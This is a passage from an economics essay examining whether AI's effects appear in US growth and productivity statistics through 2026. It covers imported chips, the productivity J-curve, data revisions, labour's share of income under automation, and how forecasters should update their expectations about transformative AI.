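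Spending patterns would also help show whether growth was approaching a ceiling. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, the regulated industries' share of spending rises from 40% to 63% within ten years. A shift on that scale, with housing and medical prices rising relative to other prices, would suggest that a ceiling was near, while a stable share would suggest that it was not.

To tell whether slow reorganisation caps growth or only delays it, economists can watch new firms that have used AI from the start. If these firms grow quickly at the expense of older competitors, as firms with newly built electric factories could, old habits are causing a delay that competition will end. If they run into the same limits as older firms, the obstacle is in the work itself or the law.

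The number of gigawatts the grid connects each year indicates whether electricity supply is capping growth or only delaying it. If that number keeps rising, construction is catching up with demand. If it stays the same while the queue of applications gets longer, the growth rate of computing will keep falling unless chips become more efficient or companies build their own power stations.

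## What growth and productivity figures have shown since 2023

The American economy has grown at an ordinary pace since firms began to use generative AI. BEA put real GDP growth at 2.9% in 2023, and Quartz reports 2.8% for 2024 and 2.1% for 2025. BEA's latest quarterly rates imply growth of about 2.3% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown at a similar rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the main series, which covers private business outside farming. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives increases of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gives the increase over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

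AI's abilities have changed far more than growth and productivity have. METR measures these abilities by how long a skilled person would need to do the hardest software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Period | Real GDP growth | Productivity growth | Task length for a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 39 minutes (o1) |
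| 2025 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 4–5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 2.1% | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

Task length grew more than 200-fold, while economic growth hardly changed. The first two task lengths come from chart data in the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), and the others come from METR's own reports.

This comparison can't show whether AI has affected output. METR's tasks are mostly programming, and a system that fails half the time may be of little use to a firm. There is also no way to observe how the US economy would have grown without AI. If AI added half a percentage point to growth in 2026 and tariffs and the war with Iran together subtracted half a point, GDP growth would be the same as if none of these things had happened.

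*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), the written guide that accompanies the Federal Reserve's data, sorts public indicators into three groups: AI's capabilities and costs, investment and adoption by firms, and productivity and labour. General-purpose technologies such as computers have tended to affect these groups in that order. On this account, today's combination of capable AI, heavy investment and ordinary productivity growth is normal for an early stage. But a technology that never became useful could produce the same combination for several years.

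### Imported chips

AI can raise GDP when companies build data centres, chips and models, and again when people use them to produce more. Building them can raise GDP even if nobody finds a use for them, so economists need to separate the two effects.

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company builds a data centre in Ohio for $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for imported chips and servers and $4 billion for American construction and wiring. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Statisticians subtract the imports only because investment already includes them, so the subtraction doesn't mean that imports reduce American production.

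People often mistakenly subtract the full $10 billion to see how the economy would have done without AI, which makes the rest of the economy look $6 billion smaller than it is. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026), Stephen Messer, who founded an AI company, similarly argues that growth would look even flatter without the more than $300 billion that large technology companies spent on data centres, chips and power in 2025. That is probably true, but the difference would be much smaller than $300 billion suggests.

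Imports make a large difference in the recent figures. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer spending added 2.5 percentage points to American growth, investment 0.8 and exports 0.5, while government spending subtracted a little (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026). GDP grew at a rate of 2.2%, so imports must have subtracted about 1.5 points, nearly twice what investment added. If half of the extra imports were AI equipment, that equipment would have cancelled almost all of investment's contribution. The true share is uncertain because Americans also import cars, clothes and oil.

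### How much the building boom has added

The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* compares spending on data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment with its trend from 2011 to 2022. It estimates that the extra spending made American GDP 0.2–0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025. Spread over the years since 2022, that gain adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. If the estimate counts all the extra spending, including imports, and imports supplied 60% of it, the total gain in American production would be only 0.1%. According to The Overshoot, its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because official methods probably miss some of the investment by the five companies that build most data centres.

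By 2026, investment in computers and software was contributing more to GDP growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment in computers rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so it added about 0.2 percentage points to annualized growth. If computers make up about 1%, they added almost 0.4 points.

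Computers and software together account for about 0.6 of the 3.4 percentage points of growth that BEA first reported. If all the extra computers were imported, only the 0.2 points from software would remain. Including data-centre buildings would raise both figures somewhat, but much of the software is unrelated to AI.

Rainey also attributes a 3.3% fall in residential investment to data centres displacing home building. Data centres used electricians and concrete that could have gone to housing, so AI's net contribution is smaller than the spending on it, even after subtracting imports from that spending.

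Building data centres raises GDP growth only while spending on it keeps rising. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, or 1.31% of American GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). They invested $131 billion in the last quarter. If they had kept to that pace throughout 2026, they would have invested $524 billion that year, and the increase would have added a little under 0.4 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports. Spending the same amount in 2027 would add nothing to that year's growth, however many data centres they built. These totals include warehouses and spending in other countries, so they overstate what AI adds in the United States.

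AI can also raise GDP through the stock market. Most of the growth in American consumer spending in 2026 came from higher-income households that had gained from rising share prices, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). If AI companies' shares rise by $1 trillion and the owners spend three cents of each dollar they gain, consumption rises by $30 billion, or about 0.1% of GDP. This effect depends on what investors expect from AI and can reverse, and AI shares were already falling by November 2026.

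Investment also accounted for about half of Britain's 0.7% growth in the third quarter of 2026, and much of it went into technology equipment and buildings. David Aikman, director of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, said this was at least consistent with a boost from AI investment, according to the Business Times. His caution is appropriate, particularly since Britain imports most of its advanced chips, and imports do not add to GDP.

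### Whether AI has made workers more productive

American productivity grew by 2.2% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and finds growth of 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025.

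Given that date, something other than AI must have started the acceleration. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and few firms can have reorganised around it within weeks. AI may have helped to sustain the acceleration.

Productivity growth of 2.7% a year instead of 1.5% makes productivity about 3.3% higher after two and three quarter years. In late 2025, about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, so by a rough calculation, AI would have had to raise their output per hour by about 8% on average to produce the whole 3.3%. If the average user instead saved one hour in a 40-hour week and spent it on equally useful work, productivity would have risen by about 1%, a little under a third of the extra growth. The one-hour figure is a guess, and people may not spend the saved hour on work at all.

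BEA's *Research Spotlight* describes a study in which the economists Highfill and Samuels compare industries that use AI heavily with industries that use it less, before and after 2022. They treat 2022 as the year when AI could begin to affect the whole economy. They find a statistically significant link between the intensity of AI use and economic growth.

In such a comparison, suppose growth rises from 2% to 4% in AI-heavy industries and from 1% to 1.5% in the others. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two increases, or 1.5 points. This is right only if growth would have changed equally in both groups without AI. That is doubtful for the years around 2022, because technology companies, which use AI heavily, hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut thousands of jobs. Their output per hour could have risen because they had fewer idle staff. Highfill and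 Samuels don't claim to have settled AI's effect, and present the work partly as a test of what existing data can show.

Changes in who is working can raise average productivity even if no one becomes more productive. Suppose 90 people each produce $60 an hour and 10 people each produce $20, for an average of $56. If half of the second group lose their jobs, the average rises to about $57.90, an increase of 3.4%. Early estimates reported by ColoradoBiz put US job growth at 584,000 in 2025, down sharply from 2.0 million in 2024. If the slowdown mostly affected inexperienced people, some of the rise in productivity came from leaving them out of the average. AI might be one reason firms hired fewer of them, but this part of the gain would still not mean that the remaining workers produced more.

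Business cycles have a similar effect. Firms often keep staff when demand is weak because it is expensive to dismiss people and replace them later. When demand recovers, the same staff serve more customers, and output per hour rises. The third quarter of 2026 fits this pattern. Consumer spending was very strong, and business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked grew at only 0.1%. But AI could produce the same pattern by letting firms meet the extra demand without extra workers.

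Single quarters are especially poor evidence. According to The Productivity Institute, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Headlines about the quarterly figure gave the impression of a boom, which the year-on-year figure barely supported.

### The productivity J-curve

Some economists think the official figures have missed part of AI's benefit. In a 2021 paper on the productivity J-curve, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms must invest heavily in new processes, skills and data before a general-purpose technology pays off. The national accounts record little of this investment, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing and rises too fast when the benefits arrive.

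Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them stop serving customers to clean up data, redesign the work and train their colleagues. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new way of working makes everyone 4% more productive.

| Year | Units sold | Unrecorded investment | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
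| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 9.5% | 4% |

The measured and true figures show the same total rise over the three years, but with different timing. An observer in the first year would think that AI had made the firm worse, and an observer in the third would see a gain more than twice the true one. Estimates of total factor productivity would have a more lasting error, because they would include the 4% as free technological progress even though the firm gave up ten units of output to get it.

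Benford, the ONS director general, fears that official data will follow a J-curve, understating AI's effect in the short term and overstating it later. He said this might already have begun in Britain and that the errors could distort policy. A government might cut spending or raise taxes unnecessarily while the data understate growth, and later mistake a temporary rebound for a permanent rise in growth and borrow against it.

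The J-curve is a sound account of how unrecorded investment can mislead people, but how much it can explain depends on how fast that investment grows. Brookings cites research that found about $800 billion of unrecorded American business spending on intangible assets in 2003, around 7% of GDP. If the share stayed at 7%, measured GDP would be too low every year, but its growth rate would be right. Unrecorded investment hides one percentage point of growth a year only if it rises each year by an amount equal to 1% of GDP. After three years, American firms' unrecorded investment would be over $900 billion a year higher, an increase of more than twice what the five technology companies invested in 2025.

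The productivity J-curve, in which firms' investment in reorganising around a new technology goes unrecorded, could be hiding a modest gain from AI but is unlikely to be hiding a transformative one. Messer puts firms' spending on generative AI at $30–40 billion in 2025. Even if they spent ten times as much on reorganising, and all of that was new and unrecorded, it would come to about 1.3% of GDP. Spread over three years, it would have hidden about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year, which is similar to many estimates of AI's effect.

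Messer expects AI to show up in productivity figures within five to eight years, compared with about 15 for computers. He has a commercial interest in that forecast. People who invoke the J-curve without giving a date can use it to explain any number of years of weak productivity growth. Their case would be stronger if firm records showed staff moving into retraining and redesign, and if the firms that did the most of this later became more productive than others.

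### Revisions

Statisticians often revise their estimates of growth by more than AI is likely to have changed it. The table gives annual rates of US GDP growth from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) and its November release, Fox Business's *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter*, and Brown.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | −0.6% | 0.1% |
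| Second, 2025 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| First, 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third, 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

BEA revised its estimate of GDP for early 2025 from a contraction to slight growth. For early 2026, it lowered its growth estimate from 2.0% to 1.6%, then raised it to 2.1% and later to 2.5%. In the four most recent quarters, the average revision, whether up or down, was about 0.8 percentage points.

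Over a full year, the errors partly cancel. The first estimates for those four quarters imply annual growth of about 2.1%, and the latest ones about 2.3%. Annual figures are therefore much safer to use than quarterly ones, although BEA revises them too. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions to every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, covering almost the whole period since ChatGPT appeared. In the same update, BEA planned to replace one of its software price indexes with a combination of three, including one for web hosting.

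Gross domestic income (GDI) provides a partial check on GDP. The two should be equal, because everything buyers spend on final output becomes income for someone, but BEA estimates GDI mostly from different data. In BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), real GDI grew at a rate of 4.4% and real GDP at 4.3%. This agreement makes a large error in recorded spending less likely. It can't rule out an error in prices, because BEA uses GDP prices to adjust both figures for inflation.

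Productivity estimates can change even if GDP does not. In March 2026, the BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 but left output unchanged (BLS 2026). Mainly because of this, its estimate of productivity growth since the end of 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, the difference adds up to about 1.2%, as large as the gain from AI in the calculation that assumes one hour saved a week.

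Such errors can last for years, as they did in Britain. The ONS originally estimated that output per hour grew by 0.7% a year between 2009 and 2019, but now puts the figure at 1.3%. In 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, lowered its productivity forecast partly because of the earlier figures, and the government responded to the gap in its finances with £26 billion of tax rises. The error of 0.6 percentage points a year was about as large as the whole boost that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI.

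### How well the figures separate the main views

Even perfect figures would take a long time to reveal a small effect, because growth varies from year to year for many other reasons. Suppose these variations are independent, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and AI adds *d* percentage points to average growth. For the effect to be twice as large as its margin of error (the standard error of the average), economists need about

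(2*σ* ÷ *d*)² years

of data. The table uses a *σ* of 1.5 points and assumes that economists know exactly how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | About 1,800 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points | About 18 |
| Jones and Tonetti, start of faster scenario | 2.2 points | About 2 |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 16 points | Less than 1 |

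With just under four years of data, AI's effect on annual growth would stand out only if it were about 1.5 percentage points or more. The record since 2023 is therefore evidence against predictions that AI would quickly raise American growth to 5% or 10%. It also suggests that Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario has not begun, because income per person grows by 4.2% a year at the start of that scenario, while total GDP has grown by only about 2.5% a year. But the figures can't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from Aghion and Bunel's, or either from no effect.

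Output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so the result of Christiano's test is clearly negative so far. This is evidence against his expectation of a slow takeoff only for someone who thinks human-level AI is very close. The figures fit the view of Kokotajlo, who expected growth to remain ordinary until late in the process. But they give it little extra support, because weak-link models and people who expected regulation or slow adoption to delay AI's effects also predicted ordinary growth for these years.

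Trammell's argument about new goods doesn't apply yet, because people haven't moved much of their spending to products that AI made possible. In May 2025, ChatGPT's standard plan had 15.5 million subscribers paying $20 a month, which comes to about $3.7 billion a year, or roughly 0.01% of American GDP. Spending on other AI products would have to be hundreds of times larger to noticeably reduce the weight of older goods. New goods may well hide a large expansion later, but they can't explain why measured growth has been ordinary since 2023.

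Economists who want to fix the national accounts can argue that GDP misses some growth. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound for uncounted quality gains is 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025, which would raise American growth to almost 5% in 2024 and about 6% in 2025. We can't refute this argument with GDP figures, because they would already include any error in AI prices. Better price data can partly test it. The updated software prices of November 2026 added a little under 0.3 points to third-quarter growth, far below the upper bound.

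## Whether GDP still tells how households are doing

AI could make GDP a worse guide to living standards in two ways. If AI makes a service much cheaper, people spend less on it, and GDP may fall even though they receive just as much. If AI takes over paid work, output may rise while most of the new income goes to the owners of data centres, software and shares. Households could therefore be better off than GDP suggests in the first case and much worse off in the second.

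### A legal memo for $20

Suppose a family pays a lawyer $8,000 for a memo about a disputed inheritance. A year later, another family with the same problem gets an equally good memo from an AI service for $20. Nominal GDP is $7,980 lower, at least until the second family spends the money it saved on something else.

The change in real GDP depends on the deflator. If statisticians treat the two memos as the same service, they record a 99.75% fall in its price. Real output is then $20 ÷ 0.0025 = $8,000, the same as before. If they treat the memos as different products, they record no price change, and real GDP falls by $7,980 too.

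The two prices come from gu-log's *The AI Revolution Might Look Like a Recession*, a blog post about an argument by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis makes the argument in full in *AI Dark Output* and expects statisticians to miss most such price falls. Statisticians have no unit of legal work to count, so their estimate of real output depends on the price index. The American consumer price index for legal services rose 4.6-fold between 1987 and September 2024, and SemiAnalysis thinks it mostly tracks lawyers' pay. Once AI drafts the simplest documents, lawyers are left with harder work that costs more on average, so statisticians might even record a price rise.

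An index that tracks the fee for one specified document would avoid that last error, but it would still miss the switch from lawyers to AI unless statisticians linked the two prices.

SemiAnalysis overstates the problem for services that firms buy. In one of its examples, a firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service from an outside provider with $10 of AI use, which SemiAnalysis says lowers GDP by $9,990. But the service is an intermediate good, so GDP never included it separately. If the firm keeps its prices the same, GDP doesn't change and the $9,990 becomes profit. If the firm passes the saving on to households, nominal GDP falls, but so does the price index for what it sells, and real GDP stays the same. This also applies to gu-log's version of the memo example, in which the buyer is a company.

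SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could do or substantially assist with tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in wages, nearly 5% of American GDP. It stresses that this is not an estimate of missing output, and that most of its evidence shows AI helping workers without replacing them. Even if households bought all this work directly, and it became almost free and dropped out of GDP, measured GDP would fall once by about 5%. That is as large as a severe recession, but too small to offset many years of rapid growth.

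People also use more of a service when it gets cheaper, and SemiAnalysis expects this effect to matter more in the long run. Suppose a writer used to buy one literature review a year for $2,000 and now orders 100 at $2 each. Spending falls from $2,000 to $200. One proposed remedy is to value each review at the $2,000 a person would charge, which gives $200,000. This is probably far too high, because the writer wasn't willing to buy the other 99 at the old price. Each of those is worth between $2 and $2,000 to the writer, so the total could be anywhere from about $2,200 to $200,000.

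### Ghost GDP

Clients gain from memos that are cheaper to produce only if law firms lower their prices. If firms face little competition and still charge $8,000 for a memo that costs them $20 to produce, GDP stays the same and clients are no better off. The money that used to pay lawyers goes to the firms' owners.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, studies what would happen if this occurred across the economy. Chen defines "Ghost GDP" as

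growth in real output − growth in total labour income

If output grows by 5% and labour income by 1%, Ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. If both figures are adjusted for inflation in the same way, this is the rate at which labour's share of income is shrinking. Labour received about 56% of American business income in 2024, and one such year would reduce that to about 54%. The name is a little misleading, because the output exists and somebody earns the income from it.

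Chen worries mainly that owners spend less of their income than workers do. In the model, people spend 85% of labour income and 15% of capital income on consumption. Chen acknowledges that studies put the share for capital income at 30–40%, and uses a lower one partly to make the test harsher. The table compares Chen's 15% assumption with 35%.

| Labour's share of income | Consumption as a share of output if owners spend 15% | If owners spend 35% |
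|---|---|---|
| 56% | 54% | 63% |
| 40% | 43% | 55% |
| 20% | 29% | 45% |

The higher figure fits the present economy better, since American consumer spending is about 68% of GDP.

Total consumption can rise even as labour's share of output falls, if output grows enough. If labour's share drops from 56% to 40%, output must grow by 26% to keep total consumption steady under Chen's assumption, or by about 15% if owners spend 35%.

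### Whether owners and investment would fill the gap

Income that owners save doesn't reduce total demand if somebody uses it to build something. In the table, the drop in labour's share to 40% reduces consumption by 8 to 11% of output, or roughly $2.5–3.5 trillion a year in the American economy. According to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*, Moody's expects the largest cloud companies to invest about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. Even the 2027 figure would offset less than half of that fall in consumption, and much of the money pays for imported chips.

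But AI that had taken over so much paid work would probably make further investment very profitable, so companies would want to build far more data centres and robots than they do now. A lasting shortage of demand is more likely if something stops them, such as a lack of electricity or a fear that customers will have no money. Governments could also raise demand by taxing or borrowing from owners and giving the money to people who would spend it.

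Spending by owners is less dependable than spending from wages because it rises and falls with share prices. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that stock-market wealth has supported American demand more than AI investment has, and is also more fragile.

If investment fully offsets a fall in household consumption, GDP stays up. A country that builds data centres instead of producing goods and services for households can therefore report strong growth while most families consume less.

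### Chen's caveats

Chen describes the paper as a stress test and doesn't claim that a crisis will happen. If wages stay the same and prices fall by 10%, workers can buy 11% more with the same pay. Chen thinks falling prices are less likely to make up for lost wages if companies keep the cost savings as profit, or if families spend mostly on housing, health care and education, which AI may not make much cheaper. Falling prices also don't reduce a fixed mortgage payment. In Chen's example, a borrower earns 50% more than the debt payments require, and a permanent 20% pay cut raises the yearly chance of default from about 2% to 18%.

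Unions, profit-sharing, minimum wages and a shortage of workers can all direct some of the gains from AI to employees. The same technology could therefore affect Scandinavia and the United States differently, because their institutions differ. AI may also create new kinds of work.

Chen ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the range of inputs Chen allowed, so it is weak evidence of how likely a crisis is.

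The evidence that AI has already held down wages is weak. Chen found that pay grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but it had also grown more slowly there from 2015 to 2019. The difference between the two periods is not statistically significant.

### Wages after full automation

Labour's share could fall much further if machines could do everything. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and assumes that computing power grows without limit. In this model, machines eventually do at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. Other work, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, may still be done only by people.

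In the simplest case, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns the value of the computing power that their work saves. Labour's share of income is therefore *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*).

Suppose *Q* and *H* both start at 100, *A* is 1, and computing power doubles every two years. After ten years *Q* is 3,200, and GDP has risen from 200 to 3,300, which is 16.5 times as large. Total wages are still 100, so labour's share has dropped from 50% to 3%.

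Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. However, further GDP growth would not indicate anything about workers' pay.

Fortune (2026) emphasises another of his conclusions, that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't essential for growth. This may protect some jobs, but it doesn't protect labour's share of income, because firms would switch to machines if pay for such work rose above the cost of automating it.

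Restrepo's result depends on abundant computing power, as his discussants Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) note in *Discussion*. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and assumes that replicating one person takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Replicating eight billion people would therefore take 8,000 to 8 million times today's capacity. If capacity tripled every year, reaching that level would take roughly 8 to 14 years.

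He also assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. If people insisted on human carers and teachers however good the machines were, pay in those jobs could keep rising with the incomes of the people who hired them. And his model has no scarce land. If rents rose much faster than wages, workers could afford more computing but less housing.

Other models give less extreme results, particularly while automation is incomplete. In the Jones and Tonetti simulation of that period, for example, capital's share stays roughly constant. Ruan (2026) reviews this literature in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* and cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages might rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI.

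### Who owns the capital

A small labour share need not make households poor if they own enough capital. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts that they will own enough. In an interview reported in Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026), he predicted that AI would shift trillions in wealth and destabilise tax systems while barely registering in official statistics. In *虚实之间*, a Chinese version of the interview in The Business Times, he says the richest 10% of Americans hold about two thirds of the country's net worth and the poorest half about 2.5%.

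These shares make a large difference in the example based on Restrepo's model. Suppose the poorer half of the population receives 20% of all wages and 2.5% of all capital income. Its income more than quadruples over the ten years, from 22.5 to 100, but its share of total income falls from 11% to 3%, and GDP growth overstates its gain almost fourfold. If it received 10% of capital income instead, its income after ten years would be 340.

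Spence therefore thinks a universal basic income would help but would only guarantee a minimum income. He would like governments to give people a larger stake in capital, for example through an account opened at birth and invested in an index fund. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, similarly proposes giving everyone a share of profits, but warns that capital could leave a country that tried this alone.

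Spence's claim that economic data miss benefits is more convincing for health care than for computers. Statisticians already adjust computer prices for quality, although he says the data treat a $1,500 computer from 20 years ago like a $1,500 computer today. Better medical treatment, however, often doesn't show up in GDP. In November 2026 he said it was much too soon to know AI's final effect on productivity, according to The Business Times' *AI can ‘lift or remove the junior worker’* (2026).

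### Taxes on wages

Governments that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue while GDP grows. Suppose a government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, GDP grows by 20%, and labour's share falls from 56% to 40%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 120 |
| Labour income | 56 | 48 |
| Capital income | 44 | 72 |
| Tax on labour income | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Tax on capital income | 6.6 | 10.8 |
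| Total revenue | 23.4 | 25.2 |

Tax revenue from wages falls by 14%, which would be a serious problem for a pension scheme that depended on payroll taxes. Total tax revenue still rises, but more slowly than GDP. It would have fallen if GDP had grown by less than about 11%.

Cheap services can reduce revenue in the same way. When a company replaces an $8,000 memo with a $20 one, the treasury loses up to $2,400 in tax on lawyers' pay and gains about $1,200 in tax on the company's extra profit. A perfect deflator would keep real GDP steady but would not restore the lost revenue.

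Governments could raise taxes on capital or computing. Chen estimates that new taxes and transfer programmes take one to three years to introduce, and owners can move some capital abroad in the meantime.

### Figures to read beside GDP

Several figures that statisticians already publish can help to show whether households are sharing in growth.

| Figure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
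| Median household income, after taxes and transfers | Whether the household in the middle is gaining | Misses cheaper services if the deflator does |
| Labour's share of income | Whether wages are keeping up with output | Leaves out households' income from capital and transfers |
| Consumption by income group | Whether ordinary families can buy more | Misses free services |
| Hours worked | Whether people are losing paid work | Doesn't show whether they wanted to work less |

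Median income is useful because a few very large incomes can't raise it. If five households earn $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, and the richest gains another $200,000, average income rises from $60,000 to $100,000 but the median stays at $60,000. Median household income is also less likely to mislead than the average wage, which can rise because low-paid junior staff have lost their jobs.

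Total consumption can hide the same problem. Chen cites estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for 47–65% of consumer spending, so they could keep the total growing while most other families cut back.

The figures are more informative together. If labour's share falls but median income and ordinary families' consumption keep rising, households are probably receiving some of the gains through transfers or wider ownership. If GDP grows while median income and consumption stay flat, the gains are probably going to owners of capital. A drop in hours worked is good for households if pay holds up and people wanted more free time, but bad if unemployment is rising.

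None of these figures would show the family's gain from a $20 memo. To measure that gain, statisticians would need to track the price of getting the same task done, whether a person or an AI does it. Time-use surveys could also show whether people spend fewer hours on paperwork.

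## How forecasters can use growth figures with other indicators

Another year of ordinary growth should make forecasters think transformative AI is less likely to arrive soon, but how much less depends on whether they expected GDP growth to speed up before it arrived.

Take an illustrative forecaster who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and then sees ordinary growth. She thinks ordinary growth was 98% likely if such AI isn't coming by 2030, and 80% likely if it is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives her a new figure of

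(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.98) ≈ 26%

If she had thought ordinary growth only 40% likely with transformative AI on the way, her probability would have fallen to about 15%.

The dispute over GDP is largely about whether the likelihood of ordinary growth shortly before transformative AI is nearer 80% or 40%. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would put it close to 98%, so seeing ordinary growth would barely change their forecast. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before the fastest growth begins, so he would put the likelihood much lower for the last few years before transformative AI. If it were 10%, seeing ordinary growth would lower the forecaster's probability that transformative AI is near from 30% to 4%.

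The likelihood also depends on the year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, but the scenario that O'Neill and colleagues based on his forecast keeps growth on its historical trend until the end of 2026. Ordinary growth up to now is therefore not evidence against that scenario, though ordinary growth in 2029 would be.

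A boom would be much easier to interpret. Fast growth would raise the forecaster's probability from the same 30% to 81% if she had thought ordinary growth 80% likely, and to 93% if she had thought it 40% likely. This assumes fast growth had only a 2% chance of occurring for some other reason, so she would first have to rule out a rebound from a recession.

Repeating the same update every year is a mistake. Treating three years of ordinary growth as independent pieces of evidence, at 80% each, would take the forecaster from 30% to 19%. But if slow adoption kept growth ordinary in the first year, it probably did so in the next two as well, and those later years add much less evidence.

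### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents forecast American GDP growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030.

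In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, but firms need not have adopted AI for that work.

The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth.

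| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These medians are all far below 30%, even two decades after AI overtakes people at most tasks. But most official and private forecasts for 2025–2029 are only around 2%, and growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% in the late 2040s would go with an American economy about 25% larger by 2050.

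The forecast ranges are wide. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, economists typically gave a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. AI experts typically gave a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%.

These answers make it possible to estimate roughly how much economists should learn from ordinary growth. On average they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Karger and colleagues also pooled their forecasts for 2025–2029, and the pooled distribution has a 10% chance of growth above 4.6% overall and above 6.4% in the rapid scenario. A bell curve fitted to these figures and the medians puts the chance of growth below 4% at about 80% overall and 60% in the rapid scenario. Growth below 4% should then lower the 14% to

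14% × 60 ÷ 80 ≈ 10%

The change is small partly because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the growth forecasts cover the five years before then. The economists say GDP could look ordinary until AI has overtaken people at most tasks.

Karger and colleagues found in their survey that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. This amounts to disagreeing about how likely ordinary growth is when transformative AI is on the way. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued instead that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly because people disagree about how capable AI will become.

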